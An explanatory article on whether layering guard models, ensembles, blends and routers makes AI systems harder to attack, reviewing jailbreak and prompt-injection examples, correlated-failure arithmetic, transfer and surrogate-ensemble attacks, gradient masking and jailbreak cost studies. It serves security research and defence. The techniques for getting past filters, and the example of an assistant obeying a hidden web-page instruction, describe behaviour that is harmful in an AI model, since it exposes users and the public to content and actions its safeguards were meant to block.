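# Does Combining Several AI Models into One System Make It Harder to Attack?

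## How models are combined, how attackers work, and what counts as added security

In a composite AI system, two or more models jointly decide what the user gets back. Most large chatbots work this way. One language model writes the answers, but a smaller model may check each question first, another may check each answer before the user sees it, and another may choose which of several large models handles the question. Image recognition systems can also combine models by having several classifiers process the same picture and reporting the label that most of them give.

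Engineers combine models to save money, improve accuracy and make systems harder to abuse. The security argument, which comes from older engineering, is that if one part misses something, another may catch it, much as an aircraft with two engines can land on one. But engines fail by accident, and usually for separate reasons, while an attacker searches for an input that makes all the parts of an AI system fail together. How well the system resists that search depends on how the designer combines the parts and what the attacker can see.

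The adversarial example, an input that someone has altered so that a model misclassifies it, is the attack researchers have studied longest. For instance, an attacker might change some pixels in a photograph of a cat too slightly for a person to notice, causing a classifier that had labelled the picture "cat" to label it "toaster".

Language models brought two more kinds of attack. A jailbreak is an input that a user gives a model to make it produce content its developer forbids. Suppose a school's homework assistant may give hints but never full solutions. A pupil asks for a short play in which a teacher reads a solution aloud, and the assistant writes the play, including the solution. In a prompt injection, someone other than the user hides instructions in material the model reads. For example, a hotel adds a line to its web page, in white letters on a white background, telling AI assistants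 to rank it first. When a traveller asks an assistant to compare hotels, the assistant follows the hidden instruction. The traveller, unlike the pupil, is a victim of the attack. In the serious cases that *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes, jailbreaks mostly aim at content that endangers the public, and prompt injections mostly target a particular person's data or accounts, for instance by deleting files or sending emails that the user never asked for.

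### Four ways of combining models

The simplest arrangement is a veto, in which the user gets an answer only if no component (a model or filter inside the system) blocks it. The typical component with a veto is a guard model, a separate model that classifies inputs or outputs as allowed or not. Designers often run the components in sequence, as a cascade, where a first filter that uses little compute determines whether a more compute-intensive one has to run. The order matters because some components rewrite or extend the prompt, and every later component then works on the altered text. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) builds a veto out of seven safeguards and treats the same seven in another order as a different system.

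In an ensemble, every model classifies the same input. The system then takes a vote and returns the majority label, or averages the models' probabilities and returns the label with the highest average. No single model can block anything, and in a vote, one model's mistake can decide the outcome only if the others already disagree.

Blending combines models at the level of single tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A blend merges these probabilities from two or more models before the system picks the next token. If one model gives a token a probability of 0.6 and another gives it 0.1, a plain average is 0.35. The system repeats this for every token, so each model influences every word of the answer.

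A router chooses which of several models answers a query, usually to send easy questions to a cheap model. Only the chosen model produces the answer, so the others add no protection.

The attacker's task depends on how the models are combined. If any one of three filters can veto an input, the attacker needs an input that all three let through. With a majority vote of three models, the attacker has to fool two. With a router, fooling one model may be enough if the attacker can steer the query to the weakest. With a blend, the attacker has to shift the merged probabilities far enough, so there is no fixed number of models to fool, and a large shift in one model's probabilities might be enough.

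### What attackers can see and how they search

Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights, can watch its internal states and can compute gradients, which measure how much a small change to each part of the input would change a score. With black-box access to scores, the attacker can only send inputs and see the model's answers and probabilities. At the most limited level, the attacker sees only the answers. The level can differ between parts of a composite system, since anyone can download some guard models while the chat model behind them stays on a company's servers. A system that reveals which filter blocked a request also gives attackers more information than one that returns the same refusal every time.

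Security researchers traditionally assume that the attacker knows the system's design, whatever their level of access. An adaptive attack is one built with knowledge of the specific defence it targets. Most adaptive attacks belong to one of four families.

An attacker with white-box access to every component can treat the whole system as a single calculation and use its gradients to change the input step by step until every component errs at once. This works very well on images. Text is harder because a word cannot be changed gradually into another word. Nasr and colleagues still call gradient attacks on language models unreliable, and one well-known method runs 500 steps of 512 queries each on a string of only 20 tokens.

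Some components have no useful gradient. A filter that returns only yes or no has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, and a random step makes the gradient noisy. The attacker then uses a surrogate gradient, which is computed from a smooth approximation of the component. Gradient masking occurs when a defence's gradients mislead the attack although the model is still vulnerable. Such a defence can look excellent in tests that don't use surrogate gradients.

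A transfer attack requires no access to the target's internals. The attacker develops the attack on a surrogate model they control, then sends the resulting input to the target. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, recounts earlier findings that attacks transfer to the extent that two models share structure, and that the alignment of the models' gradients predicts how often they transfer. This is a concern for anyone who combines models, because an input that transfers from a surrogate to a target may also transfer from one component to the next.

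Black-box search requires only the ability to send the system many queries. The attacker sends candidate inputs, scores the replies, and varies the best candidates to produce new ones. The candidates can come from a genetic algorithm, a second language model that learns from the scores, or a person. People are still often better at finding them than the programs are.

### The arithmetic of layering

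Suppose two filters screen prompts to a chat model, either one can block a prompt, and each misses 10% of harmful prompts. If their misses are independent, only 10% of 10%, or 1%, of harmful prompts get past both. This tenfold improvement is the usual argument for layering, and it depends on the misses being independent.

Write p1 and p2 for the two miss rates and ρ for the breach correlation, which measures how strongly the filters tend to fail on the same inputs (zero if they fail independently). Alotaibi and Ahmed give the exact rate of joint failure:

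P(both fail) = p1·p2 + ρ·√(p1(1−p1)·p2(1−p2))

This rearranges the definition of correlation. For yes-or-no events, the covariance is the rate of joint failure minus p1·p2, each event has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)), and ρ is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations. With both miss rates at 10% and ρ at 0.5, the rate of joint failure is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055. The pair therefore lets through 5.5% of harmful prompts, more than five times the 1% expected if the filters failed independently. The second filter catches 90% of all harmful prompts but only 45% of those that got past the first. It is still worth having, though at ρ = 1 it would catch none of the prompts the first filter missed.

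A low ρ can mislead, because ρ can reach 1 only when the two filters have equal miss rates. Suppose a filter that misses 10% of attacks sits in front of one that misses 1%. In the worst case, the weaker filter also misses everything the better one misses, so it adds nothing, yet ρ is only about 0.30.

Two filters can fail together even if they share no parts. Suppose four fifths of harmful prompts are easy and both filters catch all of them, while the remaining fifth are hard and each filter independently catches half. Each filter misses 10% overall, as before, but both miss a quarter of the hard prompts, which is 5% of the total, so ρ is 0.44. The statistical version of this point goes back to Eckhardt and Lee's work on software reliability. In Ghanem's restatement, the rate of joint failure equals the product of the two average miss rates plus the covariance of difficulty, which measures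 how far inputs that are hard for one filter are also hard for the other. This covariance can also be negative. Littlewood and Miller later showed that deliberately different methods can in principle fail together less often than independent ones would, if each is strong where the other is weak.

Misses shrink under a veto, but false refusals add up. If each of two filters wrongly blocks 2% of harmless requests, and they do so on separate occasions, the system blocks just under 4%. Ten such filters block 18%. A majority vote makes a different trade, as the sums for independent filters show:

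| Arrangement | Harmful prompts let through | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One filter | 10% | 2% |
| Veto, two filters | 1% | 4% |
| Veto, three filters | 0.1% | 5.9% |
| Majority of three filters | 2.8% | 0.1% |

Real systems can differ greatly from such calculations. When Alotaibi and Ahmed measured their seven safeguards one at a time, the results implied that the full stack would refuse 60% of harmless test requests, but it refused 83%.

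### Programs that fail together

Software engineers ran into correlated failure four decades ago. In N-version programming, several people or teams separately write versions of the same program, and the finished versions vote on each output. The method was appealing because people believed that programs written separately would fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that belief experimentally.

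In Knight and Leveson's experiment, 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program from the same specification. The program was for a simplified anti-missile system and had to decide from radar points whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not remove the same common faults from all of them. Then all 27 programs ran on the same million random inputs. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 output values differed from those of a heavily tested reference program.

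Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once. Programs from different universities also shared faults, so shared classes do not explain much. Several of the faults were subtle mathematical mistakes. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, as the task required, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at limited precision. Others overlooked one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line.

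Advocates of N-version programming objected that a stricter development process would have removed the shared faults. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that nobody had shown this by experiment, and that their own conclusion was narrower than their critics supposed. They had concluded only that these programs did not fail independently, so forecasts that assume independence may be too optimistic. They never claimed that voting was useless. A single program failed at an average rate of 0.0007 and three voting programs at 0.00004, roughly seventeen times less often. The published failure counts imply that, if the programs had failed independently, three voting programs would have failed about once in a million runs, more than six hundred times less often than a single program.

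In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. Of 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, 48 produced a program that passed the entry test. These programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected if they had failed independently. Voting helped again, cutting the mean number of failures from 387 for one program to 131 for three. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, whereas no trio failed more than 419 times. Voting seems to have removed failures specific to individual programs but left shared failures, which Ron and colleagues trace mainly to programs that computed the circle through three points when they needed the smallest circle containing them. Changing the agent or the programming language did not eliminate these shared failures.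 Many pairs of programs from different agents, or in different languages, failed on exactly the same inputs.

### Why an attacker escapes the formula

All those test inputs were random. An attacker does not have to wait for a bad input to turn up by chance, and may need only one.

The joint-failure formula has the same limit. It holds exactly for a fixed set of inputs that both components process, but p1, p2 and ρ can all change when an attacker chooses the inputs. One filter in Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack blocks text that a language model rates as improbable. It stopped every prompt with a machine-generated suffix and none of the prompts that an attack had assembled from fluent sentences, so such a filter has no single miss rate to put into the formula.

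Repeated attempts also change the calculation. Two independent filters that together let through 1% of harmful prompts look strong on a fixed test set. But an attacker who tries 300 variants of one request, each with its own 1% chance of passing both filters, gets at least one through 95% of the time. With ρ at 0.5, about 50 variants give nearly the same chance of success. By this estimate, independence helps by making the search six times longer, but a persistent attacker can still expect to succeed. These figures assume blind guessing, and an attacker who learns from each reply should need fewer tries.

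The formula does not always overstate the security of the combined system. An attack has to find one input that satisfies every component at once, and the requirements can conflict. For example, fluent wording gets past a filter for improbable text but does not help against a guard model that classifies by meaning. Components that alter the prompt complicate the search further. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore distinguish three questions: whether an attacker who starts afresh against each of two safeguards can get the same forbidden request past both, whether the two safeguards fail on the same prompt, and what an attacker achieves against the complete system. The formula describes only the second, and answering the third requires attacking the complete system.

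### Two standards of security

In cryptography and computer security, a defence counts as robust if the strongest attackers, who know the design and have large budgets, cannot reliably break it. Nasr and colleagues hold language models to that standard. They test whether a defence can be broken rather than how hard it is to break, so they give the attacker plenty of computing power. A defence that a cluster of GPUs (the processors that run AI models) can break within 24 hours is not secure in this sense. Encryption also relies on the amount of computation an attack needs, but that amount is beyond anything current technology can deliver, while people can buy a day on a cluster. Their attacks broke twelve published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. They acknowledge that an experiment can show that a defence is breakable but cannot prove that it is robust.

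The other standard is whether a defence makes attacks hard enough to stop most of the people who would really try. Few of them have a computing cluster or the patience of a research team. Nasr and colleagues themselves grant that detectors have practical value against unsophisticated attackers. The same evidence can lead to opposite conclusions under the two standards. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found universal jailbreaks, methods that work across a range of harmful requests, in every system it tested, so all of those systems fail the strict standard. Yet AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also records a 40-fold rise in the expert time needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse, between two models released six months apart. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports that the time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models. Seven hours of work would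 not stop a determined expert, but it would probably stop many other people.

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) estimated the dollar cost of finding a universal jailbreak, which they defined as one that works on at least 75% of the forbidden requests in one domain, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. In mid-2026 they tested 1,000 random combinations drawn from 67 jailbreak techniques, most of them adapted from public sources, on the flagship models of four companies. Finding a universal combination cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so they could estimate only a minimum cost for those two.

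These prices are for an attacker who already has the team's tools, and they depend heavily on the attacker's experience. Against Grok 4.5, 63 of the 1,000 random combinations were universal, compared with 385 of the 500 that an experienced attacker picked by hand. The tests also left out all methods that adapt to the target's replies, which Timm and colleagues note can be particularly effective against the most robust models. The clean results for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore good evidence that these models resist cheap, ready-made attacks, but rather weak evidence that they would resist an adaptive one.

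One person can find a jailbreak at great expense and publish it, after which others can use it for free. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) tries to account for this. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated threshold, and this one simulates how misuse would develop after a jailbreak became public, assuming the assistant then behaves as if it had no safeguards. Attackers can also take a request that one company's filters block to another company, and the cost of breaking the models that Timm and colleagues tested varied more than a hundredfold. The risk to the public may therefore depend on whichever model costs least to break among those able to do what the attacker wants.

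## Ensembles of image classifiers and the attacks that broke them

Researchers first tested combined defences against fully informed attackers on image classifiers, where gradient attacks work best. Most of the test pictures are tiny. MNIST contains greyscale handwritten digits, while CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten and a hundred classes. Researchers measure an attack on such a classifier by how often it succeeds and how much it has to change the picture.

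### Three combinations that failed

He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested in *Adversarial Example Defenses* whether combining several weak defences makes a strong one. They attacked three combinations with full knowledge of every component.

The first two defences combined parts that were meant to make up for each other's weaknesses. Feature squeezing, by Xu and colleagues, runs one classifier on three versions of a picture: the original, a copy with fewer colour levels, and a copy smoothed by replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. Reducing the colour levels removes small changes to many pixels, and smoothing removes large changes to a few. If the three outputs differ too much, the system rejects the picture. It distinguished attacked pictures from normal ones with 99.74% accuracy when tested against attacks that were not designed to evade it.

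The second combination, by Abbasi and Gagné, has one generalist trained on all ten digits and 20 specialists. Each digit has two specialists. One is trained on the digits that classifiers most often mistake that digit for under attack, and the other is trained on the rest. The idea is that no attack can fool the generalist and every relevant specialist at once, so disagreement among them is a sign of an attack.

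He et al. built the third combination from three detectors that other teams had published independently. Gong's and Metzen's detectors both learned to recognise attacked pictures, Gong's from the pixels and Metzen's from the main classifier's inner layers. Feinman's detector measures how unusual the activity in the last hidden layer is. The combined system rejects a picture if any of the three detectors flags it.

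To measure a change, He and colleagues squared the change in each pixel value (on a scale from 0 to 1), added up the squares and took the square root. Their attack succeeded on every picture against every defence in this table, which gives the average change it needed:

| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Fewer colour levels | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Smoothing | 1.57 | 0.205 |
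| Both, combined in a detector | 4.76 | 0.601 |
| Generalist and 20 specialists | 2.50 | not tested |

On MNIST, the combined squeezing detector required a change of 4.76, which is 23% larger than its better component required alone. A change of that size is as large as flipping about 23 of a digit's 784 pixels from black to white, compared with about two for the undefended classifier. The defence did make the attack harder, but almost three quarters of the increase came from reducing the colour levels.

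On CIFAR-10, the attack on the combination succeeded with smaller changes than the attack on colour reduction alone. The combination can hardly be weaker, because a picture that passes the detector must get nearly the same output with and without colour reduction, so it should usually fool colour reduction alone too. The search against colour reduction alone probably missed the smallest changes that would have worked. All these figures are upper limits on the change an attacker needs.

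The specialists raised the change needed for a successful attack by 81%. Part of that increase may be because the attacker's goal was harder. The attack on the specialists had to produce a randomly chosen label, whereas any wrong label seems to have been enough in the attack on the undefended classifier.

The three independent detectors raised the change an attack needed from 0.11 to 0.18, which He and colleagues still call imperceptible. They suspected that attacks on one detector carried over to the others, and tested this. Pictures made to fool only Metzen's detector also fooled Feinman's 92% of the time and Gong's 51% of the time. Pictures made to fool Feinman's detector fooled Metzen's only 18% of the time. An attacker who starts with a strong detector therefore needs little extra work to fool a weak one.

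### One search against all the components

The attack on the specialists is a single minimisation. Let x be the original picture, x′ the changed one and y* the label the attacker wants. He and colleagues minimised

‖x′ − x‖² + c · Σⱼ J(Fⱼ(x′), y*)

The first term is the squared size of the change. In the second term, Fⱼ(x′) stands for the scores that component j gives the changed picture, and J is a loss that stays high until those scores favour y*. The constant c weights fooling the components against keeping the change small. The formula weights all components equally, but an attacker can also weight them differently. An optimiser starts from the original picture and repeatedly makes small adjustments to all the pixels in the direction that lowers the total.

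This works because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

∇[(1/k) Σⱼ Lⱼ] = (1/k) Σⱼ ∇Lⱼ

Suppose a picture has two pixels, and brightening them raises model A's score for the wrong label at rates of 0.8 and 0.1. For model B the rates are −0.2 and 0.5. Each pair of rates is that model's gradient, and the average of the two gradients is (0.3, 0.3). A small step in that direction raises A's score in proportion to 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.27 and B's in proportion to 0.09. The step raises both scores even though brightening the first pixel alone lowers B's. The attack stalls only if the gradients cancel out, which for two models requires them to point in opposite directions.

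In practice, the gradients of different models seem to be unrelated rather than opposed. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, compared five well-known image networks and found their gradients almost at right angles to each other. If k models have gradients of equal length at right angles, and their scores respond in proportion to changes in the image, then moving all k scores by a given amount takes an image change √k times as large as moving one. Four models would double the necessary change, and a hundred would multiply it by ten.

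Exactly ten of the 20 specialists can recognize any given digit, so the attack had to fool those ten and the generalist. If these eleven models had unrelated gradients, fooling them all would take a change roughly 3.3 times as large as fooling one. He and colleagues needed a change only 1.8 times as large, so the classifiers probably shared some weaknesses.

When each component has a veto, the attacker needs a small change to the picture that fools all of them. Adding a component can rule out some of these changes but cannot create new ones. To block the attack completely, the new component must be right about every remaining change, which is difficult because a CIFAR picture consists of 3,072 numbers that the attacker can adjust. Even if the component catches 99% of the remaining changes, an optimiser can search for the other 1%. *Multi-attacks* (2023) illustrates the reduction in successful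 changes for averaged networks. It tested whether one change could make an ensemble mislabel many of 128 pictures at once, and found that a single change could attack fewer pictures as the ensemble gained networks.

Because an alarm from any one of the three detectors is enough to reject a picture, He et al. changed the formula slightly. They used the highest of the three alarm scores instead of the sum, so that the optimiser always worked on the detector that was hardest to fool at that moment.

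### Developing an attack on several models

An attacker who cannot see inside the target can run the same joint search on surrogate models. Liu and colleagues reasoned that a picture that fools several models is more likely to fool another. They tested this with 100 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection with a thousand classes. They treated each of their five networks in turn as the hidden target and developed the attack on the average of the other four.

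One surrogate was often enough to cause some mistake, though the target still labelled 5% to 39% of the attacked pictures correctly. With four surrogates, it labelled 6% or less correctly. Using four surrogates made a much greater difference when the attacker wanted one particular wrong label. The target returned that label for 0% to 4% of pictures with one surrogate and for 11% to 46% with four. The rates with four surrogates were lowest for GoogLeNet and VGG-16, which had no close relative among the surrogates, and highest for the three ResNets, which each had two.

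The changes to these pictures were noticeable. Attacks aimed at a particular label moved the typical pixel value by about 30 on a scale of 255 with four surrogates, and by about 23 with one. The larger change does not seem to explain the improvement, since Liu and colleagues saw no improvement when they allowed larger changes with a single surrogate. They also sent pictures to Clarifai, a commercial service whose models and training data they did not know. They judged that 18% of the pictures developed on four surrogates received labels close to the intended one, compared with 2% of those developed on one.

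Attacks can carry over between models even when their gradients are unrelated, because a gradient describes a model only very close to the original picture. Further out, Liu and colleagues plotted where each of five models changes its label and found that the boundaries lined up closely. A joint search ends in a region that several models mislabel, and a new model's region of error often overlaps with it.

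Later work made this kind of attack more effective and efficient. *Scaling Laws for Black box Adversarial Attacks* (2024) found that success against unseen classifiers rises predictably with the number of surrogates. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) used 20 surrogates and adjusted their weights according to the target's outputs. It needed about three queries on average to make the target give a chosen wrong label. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) showed that an attack need not run every surrogate at every step. A selective version succeeded 44.4% of the time on average, compared with 45.2% for the full version, and took 3.1 minutes instead of 5.4.

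This means that an ensemble of ordinary models can be attacked without access to any of its members. A defender who builds an ensemble from well-known architectures is using much the same set of models that an attacker would use as surrogates.

### Ensembles trained for diversity

An obvious remedy for shared weaknesses is to train the members to share fewer of them. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked thirteen published defences, including three ensembles built on this idea. They measured change differently from He and colleagues, allowing no pixel value to move by more than a limit ε on a scale from 0 to 1. Their basic tool was projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small steps that increase the classifier's error and, after each step, brings any pixel that has passed the limit back to it. Robust accuracy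 is the share of test pictures that a classifier still labels correctly after the attack.

| Ensemble (CIFAR-10) | Claimed robust accuracy | Measured by Tramèr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training term that rewards diversity | 48% at ε = 0.01 | 0% at ε = 0.01 |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% at ε = 0.031 | under 5% at ε = 0.031 |
| Mixed numerical precision | 13.5% at ε = 0.1 | 1.5% at ε = 0.031 |

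Pang and colleagues trained the first ensemble with an extra diversity term that rewards members for spreading their remaining probability differently over the wrong labels. They tested it with an attack that stopped too early, after ten small steps. Tripling the step size alone cut the accuracy from 48% to 26%, and 250 steps brought it down to 10%. Repeating the attack from three random starting points lowered it to 7%. Tramèr and colleagues then switched to a different kind of attack, which starts from a badly distorted picture that the ensemble already mislabels and moves back towards the original, and the accuracy fell to zero. None of these attacks exploited the diversity term.

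In the second ensemble, by Verma and Swami, each member makes a yes-or-no prediction, such as whether the picture belongs to one of five listed classes. Each class has its own pattern of yes-or-no values, and the system returns the class whose pattern is closest to the members' outputs. Verma and Swami hoped the system would still return the right class when a few members were wrong, just as an error-correcting code can recover a message with a few flipped bits.

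In the original results, the ensemble seemed to keep nearly 40% accuracy at ε = 0.5, a limit that lets an attacker turn any picture into the same uniform grey. No classifier can tell ten classes apart on identical grey squares, so the attack must have been failing. Tramèr and colleagues found that a chain of logarithms and squashing functions made the gradients numerically unstable. When they removed the chain and attacked the remaining scores, accuracy fell below 20%. Targeting each of the nine wrong labels in turn, with five restarts, brought it below 5%.

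The third ensemble, EMPIR, takes a majority vote of three networks that store their numbers at different levels of precision. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the three networks' probabilities and attacked the average. This attack ignores the voting rule, under which fooling two networks is enough. The researchers had expected to need a better attack, but this one was sufficient.

Other methods for making ensemble members diverse have also done poorly against careful attacks. *TRS* (2021) trains members to have dissimilar gradients and also smooths each member, because members with dissimilar gradients can still have very jagged decision boundaries. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) tested three-member ensembles trained with TRS, Pang's method or DVERGE, in which the system picked one member at random for each picture. Attacks made for one member mostly failed on the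 others, as intended, but an attack adapted to the random choice did much more damage than a standard one.

Ensembles may still provide some benefit. Philippon and Gagné (2023) redesigned the error-correcting ensemble in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*. They found it more robust than ordinary ensembles under adaptive attacks, and more robust still after they trained it on attacked pictures. Using many classifiers also slows the attacker. In *ATHENA*, Meng, Su and colleagues (2020) tested a voting ensemble of many classifiers, each of which transforms the picture differently. Under a fully informed attack, its error rates were only 10% to 20% below those of an undefended model, but each attacked picture took five times as long to make. The attack computed each gradient only once, and He and colleagues had already warned that such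 attacks can fail where repeated steps succeed, so even this modest gain may be overstated.

### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) presented a much more promising ensemble. It reported robust accuracies of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 without training on attacked pictures. The attacks could change each pixel value by at most 8 on the 255-point scale (ε = 0.031), the usual limit for these datasets. The CIFAR-100 figure was five percentage points above the best specialised defence.

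Fort and Lakshminarayanan combined views of the picture and layers of one network, rather than separate networks. The system makes copies of the picture at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, and adds noise, small shifts, and random changes of contrast and colour. This idea came from the small, constant movements of the human eye. The network processes all the copies together. The system takes predictions from many of the network's inner layers instead of relying on its final output, because an attack that changes the final prediction for a picture of a dog to "car" often leaves the inner layers' predictions as "dog".

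A rule called CrossMax merges these predictions. It first shifts each layer's scores so that the layer's top class gets zero, which stops one very confident layer from dominating. It then shifts each class's scores so that its highest score across the layers is also zero. Finally, it takes the third-highest score for each class across the layers and picks the class for which that score is greatest. Pushing one layer's score to an extreme barely affects the third-highest score, whereas it would let an attacker control an average.

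The defence seemed robust. It held up against AutoAttack, a widely used set of attacks that needs no tuning. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan optimised a blank image towards a label, recognisable features of that class appeared, as they do with models that really are robust.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, nevertheless found severe gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) had already found that seven of nine defences at a major conference depended on it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, lists three causes: a step that has no correct gradient, randomness, and long chains of computation that make the gradient vanish or explode. In this defence, the causes included randomness and CrossMax. The layer that supplies the third-highest score keeps changing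 as the attacker alters the picture, so a gradient computed at one step may be useless at the next. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had wanted this effect, which makes the attacker's search harder without necessarily removing the inputs that fool the model.

Two checks exposed the masking. Zhang and colleagues plotted the classifier's error as they altered the picture in two directions, and the resulting surface was covered in spikes. Switching off the randomness made the surface much smoother, though it still had a dip where a search could get stuck. They also applied a test from *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022). The test alters a classifier so that every picture is certain to have a successful attack nearby, then runs the defender's own attack on it. A sound attack should succeed every time, but the defender's succeeded only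 60% of the time.

The 72% model was not public, so Zhang and colleagues trained their own with the released code. It scored 61.8% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, in line with the results published alongside that code. They then built up their attack in stages, measuring each on 100 pictures:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
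| Developed on a version without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Averaging over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more averaging, a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Removing CrossMax made the largest difference on CIFAR-10. The standard way around such an obstacle is a surrogate gradient, where the attacker runs the picture through the real system but uses a smooth approximation of the troublesome step when computing the gradient. If the step only cleans up the picture, the attacker can often compute the gradient as if the step did nothing. In a simpler variant, Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with a plain average throughout, developed the attack on that version, and then tested the resulting pictures on the real defence.

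Warren He and colleagues had done something similar in 2017. Rounding colours to a few levels gives a gradient of zero, so they ran the optimiser on a network without the rounding and checked at each step whether the rounded picture also fooled the classifier. A more elaborate substitute for the rounding also worked, but on MNIST with two colour levels it had to change the picture by an average of 7.49 instead of 3.86. A defence can therefore appear stronger or weaker depending on which substitute the attacker uses.

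Next came the randomness. If r stands for the random noise, shifts and colours of one run, the attacker wants the gradient of the average result over all possible r, and can estimate it from n runs:

∇ E[f(x, r)] ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(x, rᵢ)

The gradient from a single run may point in almost any direction, but random errors tend to cancel when runs are averaged. The typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so a hundred runs reduce it about tenfold. In the last stage, Zhang and colleagues used up to 400 steps with up to 100 runs each, or up to 40,000 gradient computations per picture. That is much more work than attacking an ordinary classifier, but still trivial by the standards of computer security. Only 10.9% of pictures on CIFAR-10 and 13.6% on CIFAR-100 withstood both this attack and a second, similar one.

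The first published version of this attack had a serious bug. The attack ran in rounds, and each round measured the permitted change from the previous round's result instead of from the original picture. Fort (2025) showed in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that the changes could add up to 160 on the 255-point scale, twenty times the limit. The near-zero accuracy first reported was therefore wrong. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the mistake. The figures above come from their corrected version, for which they checked the finished pictures with a separate program.

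Fort also raised two objections besides the bug. First, a stronger version of the defence, which used all 54 of the network's layers, kept more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 in a preliminary test, though 20% is less than half of the accuracy originally claimed. Second, some successful attacks also fooled people. At a lecture, most of the audience took an altered picture of a house for a road and an altered picture of the sea for a mountain. If people agree with the new label, it seems strange to count the answer as the classifier's failure. But we can't tell how common this is from two pictures shown with a short list of possible answers, and Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their changes looked meaningful.

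An ensemble can also hide gradient masking from the tests meant to detect it. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, put a small network in front of a classifier. The network barely altered the images but made gradient attacks almost useless. On one such model, AutoAttack's gradient attacks left 92.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack also includes an attack that uses only the model's scores, and this cut accuracy to 41%, a clear sign that the gradients were misleading. When the researchers built an ensemble that picked one of three such models at random for each query, accuracy under the full AutoAttack package was 90.8%, about 50 percentage points higher than for the single model. But an attack that bypassed the front networks left 15.2% accuracy for the single model and 18.2% for the ensemble, a difference within the margin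 of error.

Better attack packages may catch more of these cases. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) builds ensembles of attacks that look for the smallest change that fools a model. But Tramèr and colleagues concluded from their thirteen cases that nobody can fully automate adaptive attacks, and the results for "Ensemble everything everywhere" and Boytsov's models support that conclusion.

### What adversarial training contributes

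Apart from classifiers with proven robustness, adversarial training is the defence that has held up best. At each training step, the developer attacks the current model and then trains it to label the attacked pictures correctly. Ensembles of models trained this way keep some robustness, but it could come from the training or from combining the models.

*Strength in Numbers* (Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues, 2018) separated the effect of combining networks from the effect of training them on attacked pictures. It compared single CIFAR-10 networks with pairs whose probabilities are averaged, training each kind with and without attacked pictures. It then attacked them all with 500 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), which could change each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255, the usual limit.

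| Model | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 4% |
| Two ordinary networks | 2% |
| One adversarially trained network | 44% |
| One wider network, adversarially trained | 47% |
| Two networks, adversarially trained separately | 47% |
| Two networks, adversarially trained together | 52% |

Combining networks without adversarial training gave no protection. Adversarial training of a single network raised accuracy under attack from 4% to 44%. Adding a second, separately trained network raised it by three more points, as did widening the single network to about the size of the pair. Training the pair together, against attacks on its averaged output, added another five. In this experiment, adversarial training of the single network accounted for 40 of the 48 points gained, and combining networks helped mainly because the developers trained them as a unit.

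Adding a second ordinary network only made the attack take longer. After five steps, the ordinary pair still got 52% right, compared with 29% for the single ordinary network. After 20 steps the figures were 38% and 9%, and after 500 they were 2% and 4%. Anyone who stopped the attack after 20 steps would have concluded that the second network made the system about four times as robust.

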